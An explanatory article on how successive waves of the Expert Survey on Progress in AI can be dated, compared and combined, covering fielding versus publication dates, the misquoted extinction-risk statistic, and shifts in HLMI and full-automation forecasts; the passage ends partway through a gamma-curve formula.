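# How surveys of AI researchers age, and how their successive waves can be compared and combined

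## The surveys and the terms used to describe them

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey of researchers who have recently published at leading artificial intelligence conferences. Respondents estimate when machines will be able to do particular tasks, when machines will outdo people at everything, and how good or bad the consequences will be. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the survey with various academic partners in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2019 a separate team, including two of the 2016 study's authors, put many of the same questions to a similar group. According to Grace (2025), the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

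A wave is one round of a repeated survey. ESPAI is a repeated cross-section: AI Impacts draws a new sample for each wave and keeps the questions nearly identical, so a difference between two waves is a difference between two groups of people. In a panel, the surveyors return to the same people. The 2019 team did both, surveying a new sample and writing again to all 352 respondents from 2016. They could match old answers to new ones for 49 of those respondents.

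*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first wave, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2019 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers 2022 and 2023 together. The respondent count for 2024 comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Two machine learning conferences recur throughout, NeurIPS (spelled NIPS at the time of the first wave) and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR).

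| Wave | Fielding dates | People contacted | Responses | Response rate | Authors sampled | Payment | First publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May–28 June 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | NeurIPS and ICML, 2015 | Reward, amount unstated | May 2017, preprint |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 16 September–13 October 2019; corrected survey 10–14 March 2020 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | NeurIPS and ICML, 2018 | — | June 2022, preprint (forecasts) |
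| 2022 | 12 June–3 August 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | Reward | 2022, web page |
| 2023 | 5–24 October 2023 | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, 2022 | $50 or equivalent | January 2024, preprint |
| 2024 | December 2024 | — | 1,580 | — | Leading AI venues | — | 2026, report (apparently September) |

A dash marks a cell without a confirmed figure. The number of people contacted in 2022 is calculated from the number of responses and the response rate. AI Impacts describes the 2024 wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but this cannot be right because its own 2023 wave had more respondents (2,778).

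AI Impacts calculated the 2023 response rate from the 18,459 email addresses that worked, and counted anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent. About 95% of those respondents finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022. Of the 524 people who responded in 2019, only 296 are included in the forecasts, mainly because the others had not answered the forecasting questions.

*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that the $50 payment came out of an experiment. The organizers promised payment to one random group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organizers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. They described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, hoping to limit self-selection by people with strong views about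 AI risk.

The total number of respondents also overstates how many people contributed to any single result. To keep the survey short (a median of about 16 minutes in 2023), AI Impacts shows each person a random selection of the questions. In 2023 the forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task was based on answers from 1,714 people, the forecast for the automation of every occupation on answers from 774, and each of 39 narrower forecasts on answers from about 250. In 2016 some of the narrower forecasts were based on answers from as few as 24 people.

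### What respondents forecast

Respondents read that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2016 team adapted this definition from an earlier survey's, under which a machine needed only to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues warned that surveys with the less demanding definition should, other things being equal, yield earlier dates. For their fresh sample in 2019, Zhang and colleagues also used a less demanding definition than the 2016 one, requiring machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They called this "human-level" machine intelligence, which has the same initials, and kept the 2016 wording for the people they recontacted.

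AI Impacts asks a different set of respondents the companion question, about full automation of labor (FAOL). FAOL is reached when all occupations are "fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents first date the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then think of an occupation they expect to be among the last automated and date that too, before giving a date for all occupations. Respondents to the HLMI question skip these steps, but AI Impacts tells them to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, an instruction missing from the FAOL question.

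The definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns occupations, describe nearly the same event, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Yet in 2016, 2022 and 2023 respondents put FAOL more than sixty years later than HLMI, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why. Anyone who quotes a date for "human-level AI" from these surveys therefore has to say which question it answers.

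Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. AI Impacts tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption." Truck driving, for example, counts as automatable if a machine could do it better and more cheaply than a person, even where the law forbids driverless trucks and every haulage firm still employs drivers. It does not count if the machine drives better but costs more. Respondents also set aside any part of a job for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

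The narrower tasks, or milestones, range from folding laundry to writing a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. AI Impacts counts a milestone as feasible when a lab with top resources could achieve it in under a year, even if no lab chooses to. Feasibility is hard to observe, since a task can stay feasible for years without anyone doing it. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked instead when each milestone would be achieved and made public, which outsiders can check but which may happen well after the milestone becomes feasible.

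### From three answers to one curve

Every respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for each event. AI Impacts elicits the pairs in two ways, assigns one of them to each person at random, and keeps to it for the whole survey. For HLMI the questions run, in paraphrase:

- Fixed-years framing: *How likely is it that HLMI will exist in 10 years? In 20 years? In 40 years?*
- Fixed-probabilities framing: *In how many years do you expect a 10% chance that HLMI exists? A 50% chance? A 90% chance?*

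Respondents give different forecasts when asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years than when asked for the years by which it reaches fixed probabilities, although consistent beliefs would produce the same answers either way. In 2023, the forecasts reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 34 years among respondents given fixed years and after 17 years among those given fixed probabilities. Nobody has established which framing produces more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts combines them.

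To build the aggregate forecast, the analysts fit a smooth curve (the cumulative form of a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points, which gives that person's probability for every future year. They then average these probabilities year by year over all respondents in both framings. The aggregate over *N* respondents is *F*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*), where *F*ᵢ(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability that the event happens within *t* years. People usually quote the year in which this average reaches 50%.

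That date need not match any respondent's opinion. If one respondent gives HLMI a 90% chance within twenty years and another gives it 10%, the aggregate at twenty years is 50%, which is neither respondent's estimate.

The fitting and the averaging both call for judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and other analysts could reasonably have done them differently. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, took the median of the respondents' curve parameters instead of averaging their probabilities. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, which fits badly with the view that HLMI may never arrive. In 2022, when respondents wrote "never", AI Impacts entered the longest time that any other respondent had given. In 2023 it entered 100 million years, and the exact size of that figure made no difference to the results.

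### Fielding, release and publication

The fielding date is the period in which respondents answered, and it is the only date that shows when they held the beliefs they reported. The preprint and journal publication dates come later. Researchers in the 2023 wave answered in October 2023, AI Impacts released a preprint in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the article in October 2025. A citation to the journal version is therefore dated two years after the answers. The gap is wider for the 2022 wave, which first appeared in a journal in that same article, although its results had been public since 2022 on AI Impacts' web page *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

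The publication date on a survey's page can be misleading. AI Impacts' page on the 2023 wave is dated 17 August 2023, about seven weeks before the organizers sent participants the first notice; presumably they opened the page in advance and filled in the results later. The results of the 2024 wave, by contrast, were slow to appear. On 31 October 2025, ten months after respondents had answered, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon", and the report seems to have appeared only in September 2026.

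The distinction also affects arithmetic. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing give a number of years from the day they answer, and analysts often report the aggregate in the same form. The aggregate forecast from the 2016 wave was a 50% chance of HLMI "within 45 years", which means by 2061 if counted from fielding. A reader who counts from the journal version of July 2018 gets 2063, two years later than the respondents' answers imply.

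### How a result goes out of date

Staleness is the gap between what a survey recorded and what the same population would answer now. A survey's age is a poor guide to how stale it is. The aggregate date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. Staleness is also different from error, since researchers may give the same answer today and still be wrong.

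A result can become outdated because the world has changed. In December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd (2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*), AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. This forecast is clearly outdated even without a new survey, but we would need one to learn what researchers now expect of the remaining problems.

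The respondents may also have changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues could match the answers of 49 people who responded in both 2016 and 2019. In 2019, this group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 14 years later than in 2016. With so few people the shift could be chance, but detecting a change of this kind requires more than one wave.

Finally, the population of researchers may have changed. The 2016 team contacted 1,634 authors from NeurIPS and ICML. Six years later, a random half of the authors at the same two conferences came to about 4,300 people, which implies about 8,600 in all. Even if all of the original 1,634 had still been publishing there, they would have made up less than a fifth of the total. A change in the mix of researchers can shift the aggregate forecast even if no one changes their mind, because groups differ widely in what they expect. In 2016, those who had taken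 their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected it in 74. The wider choice of venues in 2023 is a separate matter, because it changed whom AI Impacts invited rather than who does AI research.

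## How old survey results keep being quoted as current

Surveys of AI researchers report their fielding dates, but citations and news stories usually give the publication year, which can be years later.

### From the last answer to the first publication

The table counts calendar months from the end of fielding.

| Wave | Fielding ended | Months to first results | Months to journal article |
|---|---|---|---|
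| 2016 | June 2016 | 11 | 25 |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | October 2019 | 32 | — |
| 2022 | August 2022 | 0 | 38 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 3 | 24 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 21 | — |

A dash marks a wave without a confirmed journal article. For 2019, counting from the corrected survey of March 2020 gives 27 months instead of 32.

AI Impacts was quickest in 2022, when it put up a page of results on 3 August, the same day it stopped accepting responses. Its 2024 wave took far longer. In July 2025, a forum post by AlexChalk, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), asked for surveys of AI researchers from 2024 or 2025. Katja Grace replied two days later that the 2024 results "should be out soon". The report followed about fourteen months later, judging by its file path on the AI Impacts website, which points to September 2026. A team at University College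 London was faster. According to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), it surveyed AI researchers in summer 2024 and published a report in March 2025, seven to nine months later.

The forum request also shows how publication years mislead people looking for recent evidence. AlexChalk set aside Zhang and colleagues' survey, labeled 2022, as "a few years old", but its answers were by then nearly six years old. AlexChalk hoped to find something as recent as the survey labeled 2024, whose answers were from October 2023.

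There is a case for taking time before publishing survey results. In August 2022, AI Impacts put up a page that gave 2059 as the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, before its analysts had looked at the answers to the companion question about FAOL. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) acknowledged that leaving these answers out biased the result, because the same question had produced much later dates in 2016. The 2022 forecast for FAOL turned out to be 2164, a figure that appears in the paper on the 2023 wave, whose preprint came out seventeen months after that page. By then the HLMI date had changed to 2060. AI Impacts also suspects that the terse description of the 2022 survey helped spread misunderstandings about the survey's methods, and it published a long explanation of those methods before releasing the 2024 results.

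Journal review adds an outside check, but AI Impacts considers it "costly and slow" and thinks survey results are much more interesting early. It argues that reviewers had in effect already approved the method, because the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* had published the nearly identical 2016 survey. For the 2023 wave, the team therefore posted a preprint before the journal version. This seems better for readers than waiting two years for a checked figure, since the preprint clearly marked the omission of FAOL. Later analysis of the 2022 answers moved the HLMI date by only one year, whereas a new wave fourteen months later moved it by thirteen years. These reasons don't explain why AI Impacts took 21 months to publish any full results from the 2024 wave.

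### One survey, three years

Publishing survey results twice gives the same answers several dates. For the 2023 wave, a writer can correctly date the survey to 2023 and cite the paper as 2024 (the preprint) or 2025 (the journal article).

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, cites these answers as "Grace et al., 2025". The review does mention that the survey dates from 2023, but anyone who copies only the citation will think the answers were about a year old, when they were two and a half years old. The review also cites the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel as "Murphy et al., 2025", and the experts it quotes from that panel did answer in 2025. The two citations therefore have the same year, although the answers were collected about two years apart and AI changed a great deal in that time.

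Other writers leave out the fielding date. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, cite an older survey through a 2014 book, then describe the 2023 wave as a survey from "ten years later" and date it to 2024. Respondents to the older survey answered in 2012 and 2013, so both dates are a year or so late and the interval between them is nearly right. But a reader who wanted to know what researchers thought in 2024 would be misled.

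News coverage contained smaller errors. Gizmodo reported that the researchers had conducted the study in December, and the commentary *AI Impacts Survey* has "December 2023 Edition" in its title. Time's *Katja Grace*, a profile from September 2024, reports that Grace released the results in January but doesn't mention when the respondents answered. An error of two months hardly matters for forecasts that reach decades ahead. Journal publication caused more serious confusion by making the results look new again. In October 2025, at least one technology blog reported them as the findings of a survey released that month.

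Grace and colleagues made this mistake less likely in the journal version. The preprint's abstract gave no fielding date and compared the results with a survey from "only one year earlier", a phrase that becomes misleading once the paper is published with a later date. The journal abstract opens with "In October 2023" and identifies the 2022 survey by its year. It also no longer describes the survey as the largest of its kind, which had gone out of date, since AI Impacts mentions a 2025 survey of AI researchers with 53% more respondents.

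### A survey from 2012 with an upload date of 2025

An old survey can also look new when its paper is reposted online. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the opinions of four groups surveyed between November 2012 and May 2013. A short version appeared in 2014 and the full text in a book in 2016. In August 2025 the full text went up on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers. At least one machine-generated summary now lists it as a 2025 study, presumably because the software used the upload date as the date of the research.

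The paper's first page lists both earlier publications, and the abstract gives 2012/2013 as the time of the survey. But someone who saw only a summary could not tell from the headline forecast that the survey was old. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the abstract puts the date "around 2040-2050". The 2023 ESPAI wave's estimate was 2047, so the older result looks like an ordinary current estimate. The results agree partly by coincidence, because Müller and Bostrom used a less demanding definition of HLMI than the one the 2016 ESPAI team later adopted.

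Other answers are more obviously dated. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, three years before the upload. When Müller and Bostrom asked which lines of research might contribute most, 48% chose cognitive science and 40% chose artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI systems. Only 36% chose large-scale datasets, and 18% thought no method would ever contribute.

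The wrong date would also hide how much the respondents differed from later samples. Of the 170 people who replied, out of 549 contacted, 115 had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on artificial general intelligence that the two researchers had organized or hosted. Another 26 belonged to a Greek professional association, and 29 came from a list of the hundred most cited authors in the field. The survey is older than the 2023 wave and used different definitions and a differently chosen group, so a reader who believed it was from 2025 might compare the two and conclude, without good evidence, that researchers had barely changed their minds.

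Müller and Bostrom also reproduce still older results, from a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s and from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. The conference organizers had collected answers but never published them, and Müller and Bostrom print a selection. Of the 123 people who answered in 2006, 41% thought that machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than fifty years. Müller and Bostrom give the date of each poll, but a summary that gives one year for the whole document will omit these dates too.

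### "Half of AI researchers" and a 10% chance of extinction

The best-known claim from the 2022 wave is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. One version credited it to "a recent survey" without giving the year, so a later reader couldn't tell from the sentence that the result was old. Another compared the situation to boarding an airplane when half of the engineers who built it see a 10% risk of a crash, a comparison that *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* criticizes.

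The claim could come from either of two 2022 results, though it matches neither exactly. For the first, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. AI Impacts found that the median for "extremely bad" was 5%, with 48% of respondents giving it at least 10% and a quarter giving it 0%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* points out that the question does not ask about extinction specifically, so a respondent could have had some other disaster in mind.

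The second possible origin is a question about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10%, so at least half of those who answered gave 10% or more. This is closer to the popular claim, but only 162 of the 738 respondents answered the question. A different random group received a broader question, which covered extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and the median of its 149 answers was 5%.

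These two medians are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts suggests that the two groups may have differed by chance, or that respondents may have found a specific story more believable than a general statement, which is a known error of judgment. On either explanation, the 10% figure, which is the highest of three medians from one survey, is a weak basis for a claim about the whole field.

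Critics have also objected to the response rate. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* argues that a survey with so few replies and an unrepresentative sample should not be central to any case about AI's dangers or opportunities. It adds that the same data would support a cheerful headline, since 110 people, or 20%, gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance. The point about selective headlines is sound. It is harder to maintain that worried researchers produced the result by replying more often, at least for the median. In 2023 AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This supports the 5% figure, but not the claim that half of researchers believe there is a 10% risk.

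The 2023 wave then replaced all of these numbers. On the question about long-run outcomes, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" fell from 48% to 38%, so anyone who quotes the 48% today is using an outdated, higher figure. The average probability also fell, from 14% to 9%, according to the class slides *Thousand Authors*. The broad question about extinction or disempowerment received 1,321 answers, almost nine times as many as in 2022, and its median was still 5%.

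A version of the claim was still true in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that, across four differently worded questions about extremely bad outcomes, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. The 51% must belong to the one question with a median of 10%, because the other three had medians of 5%, which means that at least half of the answers to each were 5% or lower. A writer could still say that half of respondents gave 10% or more, but only by choosing the question with the highest answers.

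Later writers have mostly chosen other summaries. AI Impacts wrote in its account of the 2023 wave that "a third to a half" of participants gave a probability of 10% or more. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane quote the full range for that share, from 37.8% to 51.4%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which is hostile to the survey, reports that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of citations to each wave, so it is unclear how long others kept using the 2022 figure.

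A notice at the top of AI Impacts' original page of 2022 results marks it as out of date, but links to an updated version of the same page on the organization's wiki. Readers who follow the link find a better account of what researchers said in 2022. A link to the 2023 results would have shown them that the answers had changed.

### A comparison that states its gap

Using an old survey is often unavoidable, and a Harvard University study shows how to do it openly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) questioned people at a public talk on 11 March 2026, before and after they heard the argument that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, which drew on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate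 of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% before the event to 70% after it.

Kestin and Soares compare the first figure with the 5% median from the broad extinction question in the 2023 ESPAI wave. They cite the preprint as 2024, but they refer to the survey by the year it was fielded and list a "two-plus year gap" among the reasons for the difference. The gap was 29 months, counted from October 2023. Their other reasons are that their audience was self-selected and not made up of AI researchers, that they told respondents to assume companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and that respondents chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number.

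Kestin and Soares do not try to estimate how much each reason contributed, and with these data they could not. The passage of time probably explains little of the difference. Researchers' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so a tenfold rise by early 2026 would have been a sharp break. Self-selection is a simpler explanation, since the audience had chosen to attend an evening talk with that title. Kestin and Soares also make a small error by listing GPT-4 among the AI models released after the older surveys they use. OpenAI released it in March 2023, before respondents had answered any of those surveys.

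They named the gap, which lets readers make this kind of assessment themselves. They could not have made it much smaller, because in March 2026 AI Impacts had still not published the newer answers it collected in December 2024, only fifteen months before the Harvard event.

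## How the forecasts moved from one wave to the next

The 50% date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in 2023. Forecasts from other questions in the same surveys moved differently, and most of the narrower ones that can be traced back to 2016 have moved later since then.

The table shows when the aggregate forecasts reached a 10% and a 50% chance, as Grace and colleagues report them in the journal article.

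| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The answer counts for 2016 include some answers that later data cleaning would have removed. The article gives the 2016 FAOL forecast as 2136 in its text and 2138 in a supplementary table, a difference too small to matter here.

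The 2019 survey has no column because its wording differed, and AI Impacts warns that much of its data is not directly comparable with the 2016 and 2022 waves. The 2024 wave has no column because confirmed results are missing for HLMI, FAOL, safety research and nearly all the milestones, so the trends described here end in October 2023. The one milestone with a confirmed 2024 result is solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which the median respondent expected AI to do in about 2054. The 2023 aggregate forecast for such a problem was 27 years, or 2050, but it came from an average of curves, so the four-year difference may not reflect any change of opinion.

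### The two main forecasts

The HLMI date changed by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which is too little to interpret, because reprocessing the 2022 answers moved the date just as far. Grace and colleagues revised the 2022 date from 2059 to 2060 and attributed the revision to small changes in their code and data cleaning.

The fall between 2022 and 2023 is much larger. During those fourteen months, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, two widely signed open letters warned about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulating it. Grace and colleagues list these events as background and do not claim that any of them changed researchers' minds. A repeated cross-section could not show this because it records what people expect, but not why.

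The early end of the HLMI forecast moved less than the middle. The year by which HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving went from 2029 to 2027, still two years later than in the 2016 wave. The gap between the 10% and 50% years shrank from 36 years in the 2016 wave to 20 in the 2023 wave. The forecast for HLMI arriving very soon therefore changed little over the seven years, shifting slightly later.

The date for FAOL moved further and less steadily. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. AI Impacts described the two falls since 2022 as a drop of "1-5 decades" in the expected time to human-level performance. The FAOL curve is much flatter, so a small change in probability produces a large change in the date. The larger fall therefore does not mean that researchers changed their minds nearly four times as much about occupations as about tasks.

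Figures in Adamczewski's report show how flat the FAOL curve is. Under the original method, the 2023 forecast for HLMI reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The forecast for FAOL reaches the same levels in 2051, 2110 and 2843. (The published article gives 2116 for the 50% FAOL date, and Adamczewski does not explain the difference.) Between 20% and 50%, each percentage point takes about half a year on the HLMI curve and two years on the FAOL curve. Between 50% and 80%, a point takes about two years for HLMI and more than twenty for FAOL. If respondents in one wave were only a few points more doubtful than those in another, the FAOL date could shift by decades. The FAOL dates from the earlier waves also come from few people, 97 in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and Grace and colleagues report no test of the rise between those two waves.

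### Dates and distances

A forecast can keep the same date while the event gets closer. Counted from the year of each wave, the 50% date for HLMI was about 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. If researchers in 2022 had still expected HLMI in 45 years, the date would have moved from 2061 to 2067. The actual date was about 2060, so the distance had shrunk by seven years, six of which were the time between the two waves.

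Between 2022 and 2023 the distance to the forecast date shrank by fourteen years, only one of them because a year had passed. For FAOL the distance grew from about 120 years to 142 and then fell to 93.

A 50% date that stays the same from one wave to the next implies a little optimism about progress. If a respondent in 2016 gave HLMI some chance of arriving before 2022 and then learned only that it had not arrived, they should move their 50% date slightly later, because the probability they had assigned to those years now belongs to later ones.

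Forecasts quoted as a number of years can suggest a change of opinion when the predicted date has barely moved. For example, "HLMI in 45 years" and "HLMI in 38 years" refer to 2061 and 2060.

### Whether chance explains the fall

Two samples from the same population will differ somewhat even if nobody's opinion has changed. Grace and colleagues checked whether this could explain the differences between waves with Yuen's test, which drops a set share of the highest and lowest answers in each group and compares the averages of the rest. Dropping the extremes matters because some respondents write enormous numbers or "never". The team used a bootstrap version of the test, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the answers.

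The differences were significant for both HLMI (*p* = .0001) and FAOL (*p* = .0052). The tests cover only respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing, who numbered 875 for HLMI in 2023, or about half of those who answered. The other half did not name a year for a 50% chance, so they gave no comparable number to test.

Grace and colleagues ran the same test on every timing question that appeared in both waves. This table shows the results for the two main forecasts, the occupations and one of the milestones.

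| Event | Years nearer in 2023 than in 2022 | Confidence interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 | .0001 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 | .0052 |
| AI researcher automatable | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 | .0066 |
| Last occupation automatable | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 | .0264 |
| Surgeon automatable | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 | .0408 |
| Retail salesperson automatable | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 | .0060 |
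| Truck driver automatable | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 | .9080 |
| Best-selling novel | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 | .0038 |

These differences are measured in years from the survey date, because respondents give a number of years from the day they answer. A forecast date that had not moved would therefore appear about 1.2 years nearer, the time between the waves. Without that allowance for the calendar, the HLMI forecast moved by about eleven years, with an interval from roughly six to sixteen. This is a little less than the published thirteen, but far more than chance would plausibly produce.

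The evidence is indirect for the other half of the respondents, who were given fixed years. Their 2023 forecast was 34 years, which Grace and colleagues point out is shorter than the 2022 forecast of 37 years for both framings combined. In 2022, as in 2023, respondents given fixed years made later forecasts than the other half, so their 2022 forecast must have been above 37 years. The forecast for this framing therefore fell by more than three years, but the exact change is unclear without a separate result for 2022.

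A significance test also does not account for differences in whom AI Impacts invited. The 2023 wave invited researchers from more venues, although this seems to have made little difference to the forecast HLMI date.

### The narrower forecasts

The milestone forecasts moved much less than the two main forecasts. The 2022 and 2023 waves shared 32 milestones. The forecast date became earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and on average it moved 1.0 year earlier. Grace and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.0 years and a standard error of 0.18. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.35 for 32 milestones, but the average change is large compared with either figure.

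Most of the individual changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Of the 32 tests on milestones, seven gave a *p* value below .05, all toward earlier forecasts. One or two such results would be expected by chance. The largest of the seven changes was for the novel, which came 6.1 years nearer. It is also the only milestone for which the whole interval for the change lies above the fourteen months between the waves. For the others, respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing could have been thinking of the same calendar date in both waves.

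Since the 2016 wave, however, forecasts had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare, and earlier for the other three. The article does not explain why it compares only 18 tasks, although the preprint describes all 32 as carried over from 2016 with minor edits. Forecasts had also moved later for three of the four occupations (surgeon, retail salesperson and truck driver), but earlier for AI researcher.

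A forecast date can move later while the expected wait gets shorter, so the later dates for practical tasks don't necessarily reflect disappointment with progress. Suppose researchers in 2016 expected a task to take eight years, and researchers in 2023 expected it to take six. The forecast date moves from 2024 to 2029, although the expected wait is two years shorter.

The survey's design also pushes some dates later. AI Impacts kept asking about every task from 2016, including any that its own researchers thought AI could already do. If respondents in 2016 correctly expected a task to become feasible in 2020, a respondent in 2023 who wrote "0 years" would still produce a date of 2023, and the task would count as having moved three years later. Grace and colleagues do not say how many of the 15 later dates arose this way, so the count of 15 out of 18 is weak evidence that researchers had become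 more pessimistic.

Respondents in 2023 gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The six were working out the physical laws of a virtual world (12 years), replicating a machine learning paper (12), wiring a house (17), researching and writing a machine learning paper (19), proving publishable theorems (22) and solving a famous open problem (27). Four of these six were new questions in 2023, so the newer part of the list was also the harder part. Comparing the average milestone date in 2016 with the average over all 39 tasks in 2023 would therefore mix a change of opinion with a change of questions.

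### Attitudes and other answers

Support for giving AI safety research higher priority rose between 2016 and 2022, then leveled off. The surveys ask how much society should prioritize research aimed at minimizing the risks of AI, "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". The share wanting more was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The first rise, of 19 percentage points, is about four times its standard error, based on 167 answers in 2016 and 263 in 2022. The later rise of two points is smaller than its standard error, so it is not evidence of a change.

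The share of researchers who wanted safety research to have a higher priority rose mostly in the years when the HLMI forecast stayed about the same. That share barely changed in 2023, when the forecast date moved thirteen years earlier.

The wording complicates this a little because respondents compare what they want with the current level, which can change between waves. If society gave safety research more attention in 2023 than in 2022, a steady 70% would mean that researchers wanted a higher absolute level than before. The question cannot separate a change in what researchers want from a change in what they think is already happening. In 2023, half the respondents saw an extra example of safety research, about bias in AI models, but their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other half, so this small alteration can be ruled out as a cause.

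Expectations of very good outcomes fell while support for safety research rose. The median probability respondents gave to HLMI being extremely good for humanity fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. Researchers also rated a problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell as more important and more difficult than respondents had in 2016. In this problem, an advanced AI system carries out a request literally and the result is not what people wanted. In 2023, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field.

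Some answers hardly changed. AI Impacts asked how likely it is that a feedback loop, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, would make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was an "even chance". Respondents also estimated the chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically after HLMI arrives. In all three waves, the medians were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

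Respondents are also asked more directly about the pace of progress. They say whether their own area of AI advanced faster in the first or second half of the time they have worked in it. In 2016, 67% chose the second half, compared with 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The share choosing the first half was 10%, 18% and 17% in the same years. Most researchers in every wave thought that progress had sped up, but a smaller share thought so in 2023 than in 2016, even though the forecast date for HLMI was fourteen years earlier. The two results are compatible because each respondent compares the two halves of their own career. A researcher who entered the field during a boom may have seen no acceleration and still expect HLMI soon.

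### From three answers to a date

All the aggregate dates depend on how analysts turn each person's answers into a curve and then combine the curves. In an invented example of the first step, a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50 years. According to Adamczewski, these are the median answers to the three questions among 2023 respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing.

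AI Impacts fits a gamma curve, which has the form

*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/θ) *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*) d*x*.

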